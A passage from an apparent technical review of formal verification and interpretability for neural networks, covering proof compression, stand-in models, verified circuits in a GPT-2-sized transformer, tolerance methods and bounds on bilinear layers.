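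The number of cases has to fall much further before this approach can work for language models. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and prompts of only four tokens, a cubic number of cases is about 2 × 10¹⁵. A quadratic number is about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, which is manageable, but the faster proofs lost almost a third of the accuracy even on the small task.

Small errors are another obstacle. Gross and colleagues could approximate the combined table of attention scores well. But when they approximated each of the underlying matrices separately, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why random errors in a network do not accumulate.

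Later work has moved towards feed-forward layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) looks for a compressed account of how such a layer adds numbers. It argues that enumerating the layer's inputs doesn't really explain the computation and becomes impractical for larger inputs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate the proofs with a crosscoder, a learned dictionary that describes several layers with one set of features. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, this method gave meaningful bounds within a single feed-forward layer but not for the full model. The errors compound from layer to layer, as they do with line segments.

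### Proving a property of a stand-in

One way to prove a property of a larger model is to prove it for a simpler model, then transfer it to the original if it holds by a large enough margin. On a finite set of inputs, no margin is needed if both models are run on every input and agree.

Somani uses this approach to test explanations of circuits. He trains a small ReLU network to imitate a circuit and proposes a short program as an explanation of the circuit. A solver then searches for an input on which the program and the ReLU network give different outputs. For a bracket-counting task, the solver proved that no such input exists in the chosen domain. For a quotation-mark task, the program had matched every example used to select it, but the solver found a three-symbol input for which it produced the wrong mark.

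The main objection is that exhaustive comparison works only on small domains. On larger ones, the proof again needs a bound on the difference, which may be too loose to be useful in a deep network. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes connecting transformers with automata, whose behaviour is easier to analyse. If the automaton only approximates the transformer, a proof about it would also need a bound on how far the two differ before it applied to the transformer.

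### Building a model from finitely many pieces

In a larger experiment, Somani trained a transformer of GPT-2's size with sparsemax attention and LeakyReLU, a version of ReLU that gives negative inputs a small slope instead of setting them to zero. He then removed the normalisation layers through further training. The model's average prediction error (log loss) on held-out text was 3.206, compared with 3.134 for an ordinary model. Verifying the products of queries and keys still took too much computation, so in the circuit he wanted to verify, Somani replaced attention with a program that uses the tokens' identities and positions to choose where to attend.

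The finished circuit has three connections and decides whether a single or double quotation mark should close a quotation. For each of 1,280 listed prompts, the program's choice and the sign of every LeakyReLU's sum are fixed, so each prompt has one known activation path, and checking it requires only exact arithmetic. All the checks took 67 seconds. The circuit chose the correct mark for every prompt, and its choice stayed the same when every entry of the final vector changed by up to 0.01.

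This is the strongest evidence here that activation paths can support a proof inside a model of GPT-2's size, but the proof covers little of the model's behaviour. It compares only two tokens, and Somani acknowledges that the 1,280 prompts could also be checked one by one. The continuous changes are made after the last nonlinear layer, where the scores are affine, so they don't represent changes to the prompt.

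The main objection is that the proof applies to a circuit Somani built, not one the original model had learned. His searches of the trained model found no small circuit that was exact. One quotation-mark circuit was right on 511 of 512 new prompts, and the only exact bracket circuit used all 144 attention heads. Removing the two heads chosen for replacement from the original model left 1,256 of the 1,280 quotation-mark decisions correct, so the model had another way to solve the task.

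### Accepting a tolerance

In principle, a δ-tolerant procedure can handle a full transformer without replacing GELU or softmax. The main objections are that it takes a lot of computation and produces false alarms.

BEAVER shows that a different tolerance can work on models with billions of parameters. It limits the probability of any sequence left unresolved instead of loosening the network's equations, and the user can see exactly how much total probability remains undecided. But this tolerance helps only with the possible responses to a known prompt, not with a range of prompts.

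### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear maps of the input and has no activation function, can be described without activation paths. Each output equals xᵀBx for every input x, where B is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights. For an input with 768 entries, B has 295,296 distinct entries, no matter how many neurons the layer has.

This form makes some bounds on the output easy to prove. For the product x₁x₂, the matrix B has eigenvalues ½ and −½, so the output is at most ½ for inputs of length at most 1. It reaches ½ when both entries are about 0.71. More generally, if the largest eigenvalue of B is positive, the maximum output over inputs of length at most r is r² times that eigenvalue. RMSNorm with all its constants equal to 1 limits the input length to √d. If d is 768 and the largest eigenvalue is 0.01, the output is at most 7.68 for any text the model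 receives.

Such a layer also performed nearly as well as SwiGLU in Shazeer's experiments. The main objection is that the exact calculation applies only to a single layer whose inputs lie in a ball. Maximising a quadratic function over a box is NP-hard in general, as the maximum cut problem shows. Each further layer can double the degree of the polynomial, and ordinary attention adds softmax. Removing paths therefore gives a simple formula for one layer but doesn't make the whole model easy to verify.

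A developer who can still choose or change the architecture can use bilinear layers or piecewise components. Someone verifying an existing SwiGLU model without altering it needs a tolerance, a set of inputs small enough to enumerate, or bounds on a stand-in.

### Which claims the evidence supports

A counterexample is the easiest claim to establish because running the original model once can confirm it, as in the tests by Hong and colleagues. For a language model, the counterexample should be a sequence of real tokens, since a point in an embedding ball may not correspond to any text. If the two highest scores are nearly tied, the claim must also include the number format and the program used to run the model.

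Local guarantees are possible for models of any size when the set of prompts is small enough to run in full. Over continuous regions, the evidence covers small classifiers and parts of larger models. A guarantee applies only to the exact region it was proved for. Somani's solver found a failure on a short synthetic input outside his 1,280 prompts. This doesn't contradict the proof, but it shows that the result can't be extended to quotation marks in general.

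An explanation of one output can be exact without predicting any other output, as with an attribution graph built from frozen attention weights. To support a broader symbolic claim, the explanation has to make predictions for a stated set of inputs, and these must be shown to be correct for every input in that set. The failed quotation-mark program shows why agreement on examples isn't enough.

Proving statements about all inputs is currently practical for very small models or very simple properties. Gross and colleagues proved an accuracy bound over all 16.8 million inputs to their model, while the crosscoder proof gave no useful bound for a full language model. Simple limits, such as the maximum output of one bilinear layer, can hold for every prompt in a model of any size. Developers can also enforce some properties outside the network. If the decoding program always removes a forbidden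 token from the candidates before choosing the next token, the model can never output the forbidden one, though it may still express the same meaning with other tokens.
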